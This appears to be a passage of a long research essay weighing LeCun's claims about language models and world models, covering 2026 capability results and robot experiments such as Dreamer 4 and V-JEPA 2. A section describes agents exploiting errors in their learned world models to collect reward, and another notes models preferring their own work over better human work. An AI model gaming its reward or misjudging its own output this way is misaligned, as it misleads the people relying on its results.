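Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have an error rate of 0.001%. The probability that the answer is correct is about 60%, whereas it would be about one in 23,000 if every token had an error rate of 1%. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer, this probability still falls exponentially, only more slowly. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues have to assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. That may be true of a rambling essay, but it seems doubtful for a proof.

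The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. Suppose that at each step, a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track, and a model that is off track has a 20% chance of returning. In the long run, it will be on track 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95% of the time. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* notes that when a model reasons aloud, the chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer, which the formula does not allow.

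An external checker helps even more. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, it gets the whole proof right in about one of 38,000 attempts. If a proof checker such as Lean rejects each wrong step and the model can try each step up to five times, the success rate rises to 99.9%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each valid step also leads towards the theorem, which a checker can't guarantee. Miranda proposes to compare the two kinds of formula with the success rates of real systems, but has not yet reported any results.

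LeCun's reply to the use of checkers is that a system in which one network proposes many answers and another picks the best is no longer a "pure" language model (LeCun and Manyika). The distinction is fair, but if the premise covers only pure language models, it doesn't apply to many of the systems people now use.

### Imitation and Sutskever's projection

In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that language systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He argues that training a network to predict people's words rewards it for sounding like them, whether or not it has a model of what they are writing about. In the 2024 interview, he says that developers can fine-tune a system on the questions most people ask, but that a long tail of unusual ones remains. He compares the resulting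 system to a giant lookup table.

LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that a system could probably build a world model by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words. In an earlier interview, *Yann LeCun* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called it pointless to argue over whether systems that learn by prediction do "just statistics", because intelligence may itself be statistics of a particular kind.

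Training also no longer consists only of imitation. As LeCun acknowledges in his conversation with Manyika, a system can rate its own output by running the programs it writes and checking its proofs. A proof that reads well but has a gap earns no reward. Most questions cannot be checked this way, and human raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The imitation argument therefore remains stronger for advice and analysis than for mathematics and code.

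Ilya Sutskever disagrees with the argument at a more basic level, because he thinks imitating text well enough requires a world model. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview from the day after GPT-4's release, he grants that a network seems to learn only statistical correlations. But he says that to compress those correlations really well, the network has to learn a representation of the process that produced the text. Since that process includes people and the world they write about, he calls text a projection of the world.

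For example, suppose a story contains the words "Ann locked the bedroom door and took the key to work. Bob pushed the door, and it". A network that keeps track of the lock might give "stayed shut" a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. One that has learned only that doors usually open when people push them might give it 0.2, for a penalty of 1.61. Training therefore favours the first network.

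This shows that the incentive exists, but not that it is strong enough. If a lock matters only once in a million tokens, keeping track of it lowers the average penalty by 0.0000015 per token, and training may make many easier improvements first. This is why Sutskever's condition that the network compress "really well" matters. The network that learned taxi routes through Manhattan predicted legal turns almost perfectly even though its street map was incoherent.

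A projection also loses information. A cylinder and a ball can cast the same round shadow, and only a second shadow from the side would tell them apart. Text on the internet describes most things from many sides, which helps Sutskever's case, but a network can't recover a fact that has left no trace in any text.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, sides with Sutskever. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, he finds the work on Othello-GPT compelling and adds that a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. This suggests that the model represents what the instructions mean separately from their wording, but it is weaker evidence that the model understands physical events such as a cup falling.

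Sutskever has since become more critical of current systems. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he says they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calls this very fundamental. He could still believe that text contains enough information, since a system may learn inefficiently from good data.

### What language models could do by late 2026

Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes that proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). It came with a version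 for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so fluent text that fooled its readers cannot explain this success.

Agents based on language models also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from summer 2026. According to its *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

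These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve or imitate. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October that the models' method does well in areas with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics. But "predictable" poorly describes a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 150 years.

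The results are weaker evidence about models' grasp of the physical world. A model can learn about prime numbers from text because their definition determines all their properties, just as a program's code determines what it does. Forecasting is a better test because it concerns real events, but a model can forecast an election well without predicting the effects of its own actions. In CivWorldBench, the models that forecast a strategy game well were poor at predicting what an intervention would change.

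LeCun's examples on the other side come from the physical world. He said in Seoul that no robot can yet do a task without being trained for it, and that there are still no level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that it would be strange to call an AI superintelligent if it still can't drive.

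The gap is real, but it has several causes. Besides an understanding of the world, a household robot needs reliable hands, fast control and enough recordings of robots at work, and a company has to be sure that the robot won't hurt anyone. A better understanding of the world wouldn't provide any of these. The comparison with the teenager also leaves out what the teenager learned before driving lessons, which LeCun himself stresses. A fair comparison would measure how quickly a person and a machine learn to drive after each has had years of other experience.

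Spatial reasoning is more direct evidence because it doesn't require physical manipulation. 蒋 reports Mitchell as saying that language models make many mistakes when users upload maps and ask about them, or when the models have to work out what will happen in a physical scene. In the same article, Josh Tenenbaum says that nobody designed these models for everyday tasks such as folding laundry. That may explain the failures, but it doesn't show that further training couldn't fix them.

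Language models also have weaknesses in office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

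These results are evidence that language models are not yet as generally capable as people, but they give little support to LeCun's explanation, because telling an important finding from a trivial one doesn't require early experience with physical objects. This kind of poor judgment looks more like the lack of metacognition that Mitchell describes.

### Which tasks count as general?

LeCun and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, had an exchange in July 2026 in which the main issue was which tasks count as general. On the evidence above, language models have made substantial progress towards generality if it means proving theorems, writing software and forecasting events, but not if it has to include driving and housework.

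It is difficult for LeCun to insist on the second list, because he holds that human intelligence is specialised. If it is, then driving and loading a dishwasher test human specialities, and a machine that failed them would be unlike us but not necessarily less general. People who are paralysed may never do either, and that doesn't make them less intelligent. But success in mathematics doesn't prove generality either, since a machine can be good at a single intellectual task, like the $30 gadget LeCun cites, which can only play chess.

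A better test would be how quickly a system learns tasks that its developers did not prepare it for. This is close to what people in the debate usually mean by general intelligence, and it favors neither physical nor abstract tasks. The record of language models also looks less impressive by this test, because developers train them heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

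### Why the premise has become harder to test

The language premise applies to systems trained mainly on text, but fewer and fewer leading systems fit that description. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* notes that GPT-4 could already read images in March 2023. A year later, LeCun dismissed such additions as "hacks", partly because developers did not train the models on video. Leading models are now trained on images and video, and also in software environments, where they run commands and get back the results.

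Both success and failure are therefore hard to interpret. If such a model reasons well about a falling cup, a supporter of the premise can credit the video. If it reasons badly, a critic can say that it needs more video, and LeCun can say that it is still fundamentally a language model.

To help test the premise, researchers could train several models of the same size with the same amount of computing, some on text alone and others on a mixture of text, video and interaction. They could then compare how well the models predict the results of actions nobody has described to them. If the text-only models stopped improving at some level while the others continued, that would support the premise, but it would not show what a much larger text-only model could do.

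### How the predictions have fared

The premise has failed most clearly on what token-by-token generation could achieve. In posts collected in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training could make errors rarer, but that solving the problem would require non-autoregressive models, which don't produce each token from the ones before it. Most leading models are still autoregressive, and they now write long proofs that a computer can verify. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* restates his argument with the claim that models would need a huge collection of their own mistakes with human corrections, and that such a collection was unlikely ever to exist. Developers got around this by letting models make their own mistakes on checkable tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeeded.

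LeCun predicted in 2024 that many systems able to plan their answers would appear within a few years, and that their design would be "extremely different" from autoregressive language models. He was right about the timing but mostly wrong about the design, since the reasoning models that followed are largely language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Newport made a similar mistake in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* when he wrote that language models can't iterate because information passes through them in only one direction. That is true while the model produces a single token, but it reads its own earlier text before producing the next one, so it can try an approach, find a problem and start again. It can also use more computation on harder questions. Writing 10,000 tokens of working takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as writing a ten-token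 answer.

The statements about physical skills still hold. No language model has learned to drive in 20 hours, or to clear a table and fill a dishwasher after being shown once, as LeCun says a ten-year-old can. The prediction that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence has not been disproved either, but mainly because almost nobody at the leading companies is still trying to achieve it that way.

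Other predictions were too vague to judge. Newport wrote that language models would never manage "true planning", but a defender of this prediction could dismiss any planning they do as not true planning. Browning and LeCun did not specify how close a system would have to come to human intelligence to "approximate" it. LeCun said that the smartest AI systems have less common sense than a house cat, but he did not offer a test that could be given to both. A speaker in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* predicted a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years, but it is unclear whether a language model with a video encoder and a planner would count as one.

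Supporters of language models complain that critics keep changing the test. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* recalls that in January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. According to the post, critics respond to each larger model by finding slightly harder problems and declaring that these are the ones that need true intelligence. The complaint is fair against anyone who said that a particular problem was out of reach for language models. It doesn't apply to LeCun's driving test, which he has used in much the same form since at least 2022.

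## The premise that building world models yields more general agents

The construction premise is that deliberately building and training world models will yield more general agents. A good test would give two agents the same data and computing power, equip only one with an explicit world model, and compare them on tasks that neither has practised. If the agent with the world model also had more data or a larger network, its success would be weak evidence that the world model helped.

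*World Action Planner* (2026) includes a comparison close to this design. An AI agent controlling a robot simulates possible actions in a world model before it chooses one. The baseline is the same agent with the same prompts and controller, but it carries out its proposals without simulating them. The baseline is also warned about common mistakes, so that it does not lose merely because it has never seen them in simulation. The paper can therefore attribute its planner's advantage to the simulated futures and the search over actions.

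### Three separate benefits

A world model could help the robot in the four-room flat in three ways. The robot could learn the way to its charger in 20 trips instead of 200 by practising in imagination between trips. If it already knows the flat, it could choose a better route when the door sticks. It could also fetch the post the first time its owner asks. People often cite evidence for one of these benefits as if it supported the others.

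Only success at new tasks is direct evidence of generality. MuZero plans very well with a learned model, but a copy trained on Go can't play chess. Learning from less experience also matters when the task is new, because general intelligence in this debate includes needing little extra training.

Agents can also use world models at different stages. Zhu distinguishes planning with the model while acting, practising on experience the model simulates, and acting directly through a policy that draws on the same knowledge. The main systems differ in which of these they do.

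### Dreamer and the Minecraft diamond

Hafner's Dreamer agents practise in imagined scenarios. Their best-known test is collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third Dreamer was the first program to do this from scratch without human data, and that every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps. When the researchers blocked different learning signals, they found that Dreamer depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on learning to predict rewards. This supports the idea that an agent can build its skills on knowledge of the environment that isn't tied to a task.

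A physical robot can't make 100 million clumsy attempts, however. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the trial and error. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, including their key presses and mouse movements, and did not play the game itself until the test. Its training had three stages:

1. It learned to compress the video, then to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
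2. It learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks marked in the recordings, and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. It practised inside its world model. Starting from a recorded moment, it generated the results of its own actions and shifted its policy towards those that turned out better than expected.

Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. A direct policy trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. That policy was built on Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from far more images and text than Dreamer 4 had.

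Before it practised in imagination, Dreamer 4 had the pretrained world model and had learned to imitate the players. This intermediate version already did better than the policy built on Gemma 3, so learning to predict video had produced a representation useful for acting. Practice in imagination then raised success rates further, especially for the harder items, and made the agent faster.

These results are good evidence that a world model can help an agent learn without interacting with its environment and improve on the behaviour it has watched. They are not evidence about new tasks, because the agent was tested in new worlds of the same game and the recordings contained labelled examples of the tasks. The researchers also gave the agent a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to the diamond during the test, so it did not have to work out the sequence itself.

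### V-JEPA 2 in unfamiliar laboratories

V-JEPA 2 plans while it acts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes tests of the model's robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data.

The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a certain place. It searches for its next movement much as PlaNet does, trying hundreds of candidates in each of ten rounds, but it scores each one by how close the predicted representation is to that of the goal picture.

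The team compared it with Octo, an older direct policy:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot movements before the team trained it further on a dataset called Droid. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from only 23,000 recordings in Droid. The success rates are rough, since each is based on 20 attempts. The robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, although picking up a box requires grasping it.

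This shows that a world model can work in unfamiliar rooms after learning from fairly little robot data. But people did much of the planning. For the longer task, they supplied one goal picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, and the robot switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of movements. In the reported timing comparison, it planned only one movement ahead. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

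Planning took 16 seconds per movement, or almost five minutes for 18 movements. With Cosmos, a video generator, planning took four minutes per movement, and the robot never completed the pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's case for predicting abstract representations instead of video frames, at least for planners that must try many actions.

LeWorldModel, from 2026, does the same kind of planning with much less computing power. It has about 15 million parameters and can train on a single GPU in a few hours. It was tested on simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position, so the results mainly show that a small model can plan efficiently in an environment it has learned. That is useful for research, but still far from a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

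### Practising in generated worlds

Dreamer 4 trains in a model of one game. Robot developers hope to use video generators trained on footage of a much larger part of the world. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes DreamGen, which generates videos of a robot at work and turns them into training examples. A humanoid robot trained on these examples learned 22 new behaviours, although the recordings of people controlling it remotely covered only one task. NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1 used about 300,000 generated examples of this kind.

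DreamGen is relevant to new tasks and also shows that an agent can benefit from a world model without containing one. Its video generator supplies training examples, and a direct policy can learn from them and act without simulating anything. Building world models could therefore yield more general agents even if the most general robots had no explicit predictor.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses generated worlds for a narrower purpose: to prepare its cars for rare cases of a task they can already do. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, is a simulator built on Genie 3 that produces both camera images and laser-sensor readings. Engineers can use it to create situations that cars almost never record, such as a tornado near the road. Waymo's taxis were already carrying passengers without a driver before this simulator existed, so their basic ability to drive doesn't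 depend on it.

Video generators also have the fewest training examples of rare events. If a simulated car skids unrealistically on a flooded road, the driving system may learn the wrong response, and engineers may have no recording that would reveal the mistake. Real-road tests of systems trained with and without generated scenes would show how much this matters.

### How few benchmarks compare the two approaches

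Current robotics research is largely divided between two kinds of policy. A vision-language-action model is a direct policy. It usually starts from a network trained on images and text, and maps a camera image and an instruction to movements. A world-action model usually starts from a video generator, and predicts future frames as well as movements. If o is the current image, ℓ the instruction, A the next few movements and O the frames that follow, they learn:

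direct policy: p(A | o, ℓ)
world-action model: p(O, A | o, ℓ)

A world-action model does not necessarily plan in LeCun's sense. It can generate a single future in which the task goes well, along with the movements to achieve it, without comparing the results of different actions. Some systems, such as Cosmos Policy, also estimate how good the predicted futures are and can use those estimates to plan.

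*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks published between 2017 and 2026, looking for ones that could show whether prediction helps robots act. Of these, 113 measure whether a system completes tasks, 43 measure only the quality of its predictions or generated video, and 4 turn predictions into actions and score the result. Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare a direct policy with one that uses a world model. Another 11 make a partial comparison, and the remaining 138 accept any kind of system without comparing the two.

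Even 11 may be too high. The survey's definition requires a benchmark to run both a vision-language-action policy and a world-model policy. Its table of capabilities marks seven benchmarks as meeting this condition, but six date from 2019 to 2022, before robots used such policies. In five of those six, no agent acts. The seventh, LIBERO-Mem, appears as a full comparison in one table and a partial one in another.

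Jena and colleagues answer the question in their survey's title with "we cannot yet tell". That is a fair conclusion about the benchmarks, but they did not set out to assess the experiments in individual papers, and a few of those experiments do compare the approaches.

### The best-matched experiment

In the most careful of these comparisons, *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two world-action models with the same video network, data and training budget. Both learned to predict future frames, but only one could use its prediction when choosing movements. The other dropped the future frames when it acted, as some recent designs do to save time.

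The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. To test changed scenes, the researchers varied features such as the camera position, lighting, background and wording of the instructions. To test new tasks, they trained on three of LIBERO's four task groups and tested on the fourth, holding out each group in turn. The table also includes π0.5, a strong direct policy from the company Physical Intelligence that was trained on a lot of other robot data.

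| Test | Uses the predicted future | Drops it | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% | not in the comparison |
| Familiar tasks in changed scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% | 84.4% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% | not run |

Using the prediction made almost no difference on familiar tasks, but it helped when the scene changed or demonstrations were scarce. A researcher who tested only familiar tasks could therefore conclude, as earlier papers did, that prediction is useless when the agent acts.

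The new tasks test generality most directly, and all the policies failed most of them. Even π0.5, with its extra robot data, succeeded less than 10% of the time. Lingbot-VA, a world-action model that had also learned from other robot data, succeeded 15.2% of the time.

The large difference appeared when the models trained beforehand on video of the new tasks. The video contained no record of the robot's movements, so the model had to work them out from what it had learned on other tasks. Only the version that used its prediction could do this. On a real robot with two arms, a modified version of the model rose from 2.2% to 87.8% on a new sorting task after training on such video. Learning a task by watching it is a step towards generality, although it is easier than doing a task without having seen it.

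The comparison with direct policies is weaker here. Zhou and colleagues assumed that video without action labels is useless to a direct policy, so they reused its earlier score. But Kadam and Parsa list direct policies that learn from such video by inferring a code for the action between two frames, much as the first Genie did. A fair test would give the same video to one of these policies.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the robot hardly needed to generate the future. Their video network starts with random noise in place of the future frames and refines it in ten steps. When they stopped after one step, with the future frames still pure noise, they kept nearly all the benefit. On one group of tasks, that first step raised the success rate by 8 to 90 percentage points over the version without future frames, depending on the test. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points. When the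 researchers replaced the noise with zeros, most of the benefit disappeared.

As it prepares to predict, the video network apparently computes something the policy can use without a finished picture. This is consistent with LeCun's view that generating every pixel is wasteful, but it weakens the idea that the robot succeeds by evaluating a simulated outcome. The benefit may come instead from a better representation of the present scene and how it is likely to change.

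### Comparisons between leading systems

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared leading world-action models with leading direct policies on eight simulated benchmarks and found no substantial overall difference. World-action models tended to do better in conditions like those of their training, while direct policies tended to do better in unfamiliar conditions. The systems also differ in their data and design, so these results don't isolate the effect of predicting the future.

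The cleanest comparison by Wang and colleagues is between StarVLA, a direct policy, and Fast-WAM, a world-action model, because neither was trained on a large collection of other robot data. In changed scenes, StarVLA scored 74.1% and Fast-WAM 51.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that build up as a model predicts far into the future. Fast-WAM can't build up such errors when it acts, because it drops the future frames. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues on the same benchmark, a matched version that kept those frames scored 67.7%, and the improved version that stops at noise scored 79.5%. Much of StarVLA's lead may therefore come from comparing it with Fast-WAM rather than a stronger world-action model.

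On real robots, Wang and colleagues' world-action model did better than π0.5. With a single arm, it succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts at stacking, putting away and hanging objects, against 66 for π0.5. With two arms, on a harder set of tasks, it succeeded 24.4% of the time, against 12.8% for π0.5. The results are encouraging for world-action models, but the team was testing its own system, and π0.5 was no longer the best direct policy in the simulated tests.

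According to Kadam and Parsa, the 14-billion-parameter world-action model DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as leading direct policies on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. It trained on about 500 hours of varied robot recordings and could adapt to a different robot after 30 minutes of that robot's unstructured play. This is the most direct evidence that building world models yields more general agents, because it shows both better performance on new tasks and adaptation with little extra training. However, the progress measure gives credit for partly completed tasks, and the systems started from different pretrained networks.

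*Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared how the two kinds of robot behave, as well as whether they succeed. World-action models often moved the target object further towards its goal and disturbed other objects less. The paper calls this evidence associative because it compared finished systems instead of adding or removing prediction within one system.

### When an agent exploits its model's errors

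An agent that searches a world model for good outcomes will also find the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent found one that let it stop the simulated monsters from firing. The more an agent practises in the model, the more chances it has to find such mistakes.

Hafner and colleagues describe an error that an agent could exploit. They asked a person to build a wall in Oasis, the generated version of Minecraft. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures on its own. An agent rewarded for building walls there would learn to place a few blocks and wait. A person completed 14 of 16 such tasks in Dreamer 4's model, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis.

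The researchers taught the agent to imitate recordings in which players accomplished a task, but trained the world model on an unselected sample. Training the world model only on those successes would have made its predictions too optimistic, like those of the robot that watched its housemate avoid locked doors.

Their other precaution was a penalty for straying from the way people played. It compares the new policy π with a frozen copy of the imitation policy, π₀:

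penalty = 0.3 × Σ π(a) ln [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

The sum runs over the possible actions. If the new policy always chooses an action that people choose 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.15. If people choose that action only once in a thousand times, the penalty is 2.1. Practice can therefore make the agent more consistent at what people already do, but it will seldom lead the agent to something they almost never do.

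V-JEPA 2's planner is similarly restricted to movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because longer ones are rare in its training data. Such limits answer the objection well when an agent faces familiar tasks, but less well when the claim is about generality, since a new task may require actions that nobody has recorded. Varied training data would widen the range in which the model is reliable. The agent can also check its predictions as it acts, as DreamZero does when it replaces its predicted frames with real ones after each short series of movements.

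### The shortage of recorded actions

Internet video comes without a record of the actions behind it, and recording robots is slow and expensive.

Dreamer 4 provides the best reply. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but hid most of the actions. They scored how closely its predicted frames matched real ones, with 0% set by a model trained on no actions and 100% by a model trained on all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%.

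What the model learned about actions also carried over to unfamiliar places. The researchers trained a model with actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, along with video, but no actions, from two other regions that look quite different. When it predicted the effects of actions in those regions, it reached 76% and 80% on the two measures.

So a model can learn most of what it needs from video alone, at least within one game. The keys do the same things everywhere in Minecraft, which makes the problem easier than it is for robots. Two robot hands may need different movements to open the same jar, and video doesn't show how hard either one is gripping. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that robots can get some of the same benefit from video, but their video showed tasks close to those the robot had already practised.

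### Direct policies have improved too

Wang and colleagues compared direct policies, which don't use world models, with world-action models in LIBERO's changed scenes. Physical Intelligence's π0, a direct policy from 2024, scored 53.6%. Two later direct policies, its successor π0.5 and Qwen-RobotManip, from 2026, scored 84.4% and 89.0%. The best world-action model scored 83.4%. Anyone who credits world models with the recent progress of robots has to explain why robots without them have progressed about as fast.

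High scores can exaggerate what direct policies have learned. Kadam and Parsa report that π0 and another direct policy, OpenVLA, scored above 90% on ordinary LIBERO tasks but fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. The policies had learned to reach for where the object usually was. The newer π0.5 did better but scored only 38% on one group of tasks. More varied data seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

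World-action models can do badly when the camera moves. Wang and colleagues' system scored only 33.8% in that test, although it did well under most other changes. They suggest that predicting detailed frames makes a robot sensitive to irrelevant changes in the image. Being-H0.7, which uses representations from a JEPA encoder, scored 82.0% in the same test. That fits LeCun's argument, but Being-H0.7 was also trained on much more data from single-armed robots. ImageWAM, which predicts just one future image, scored 80.8% without such training.

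The two approaches are also merging. Kadam and Parsa found that two of the 22 direct policies in their main table now predict future observations, while some world-action models have gained the reasoning abilities of language models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced in October and November 2026, are general models that control robot arms differently, by planning the task and writing and running code. Google has not published enough to show how well this method generalises, but it gives engineers another alternative to compare with a learned world model.

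### AMI Labs and World Labs

The two companies most closely associated with the premise have published little evidence on it. The clearest demonstration of AMI Labs' approach on a robot is still V-JEPA 2, which comes from Meta and predates the company. LeCun and Balestriero's October result concerned how well a small model represents the world, which is only one thing a general agent needs.

World Labs' Marble generates scenes but doesn't choose actions, so it could contribute to general agents only by giving other systems more environments to train in. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a robot policy in a thousand Marble rooms and another in a thousand rooms built by hand, then comparing how the two perform in real homes.

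Both companies are secretive, so the lack of such results is weak evidence that their ideas are wrong. Without those results, outsiders must judge the premise mainly from Dreamer, V-JEPA 2 and the robot comparisons.
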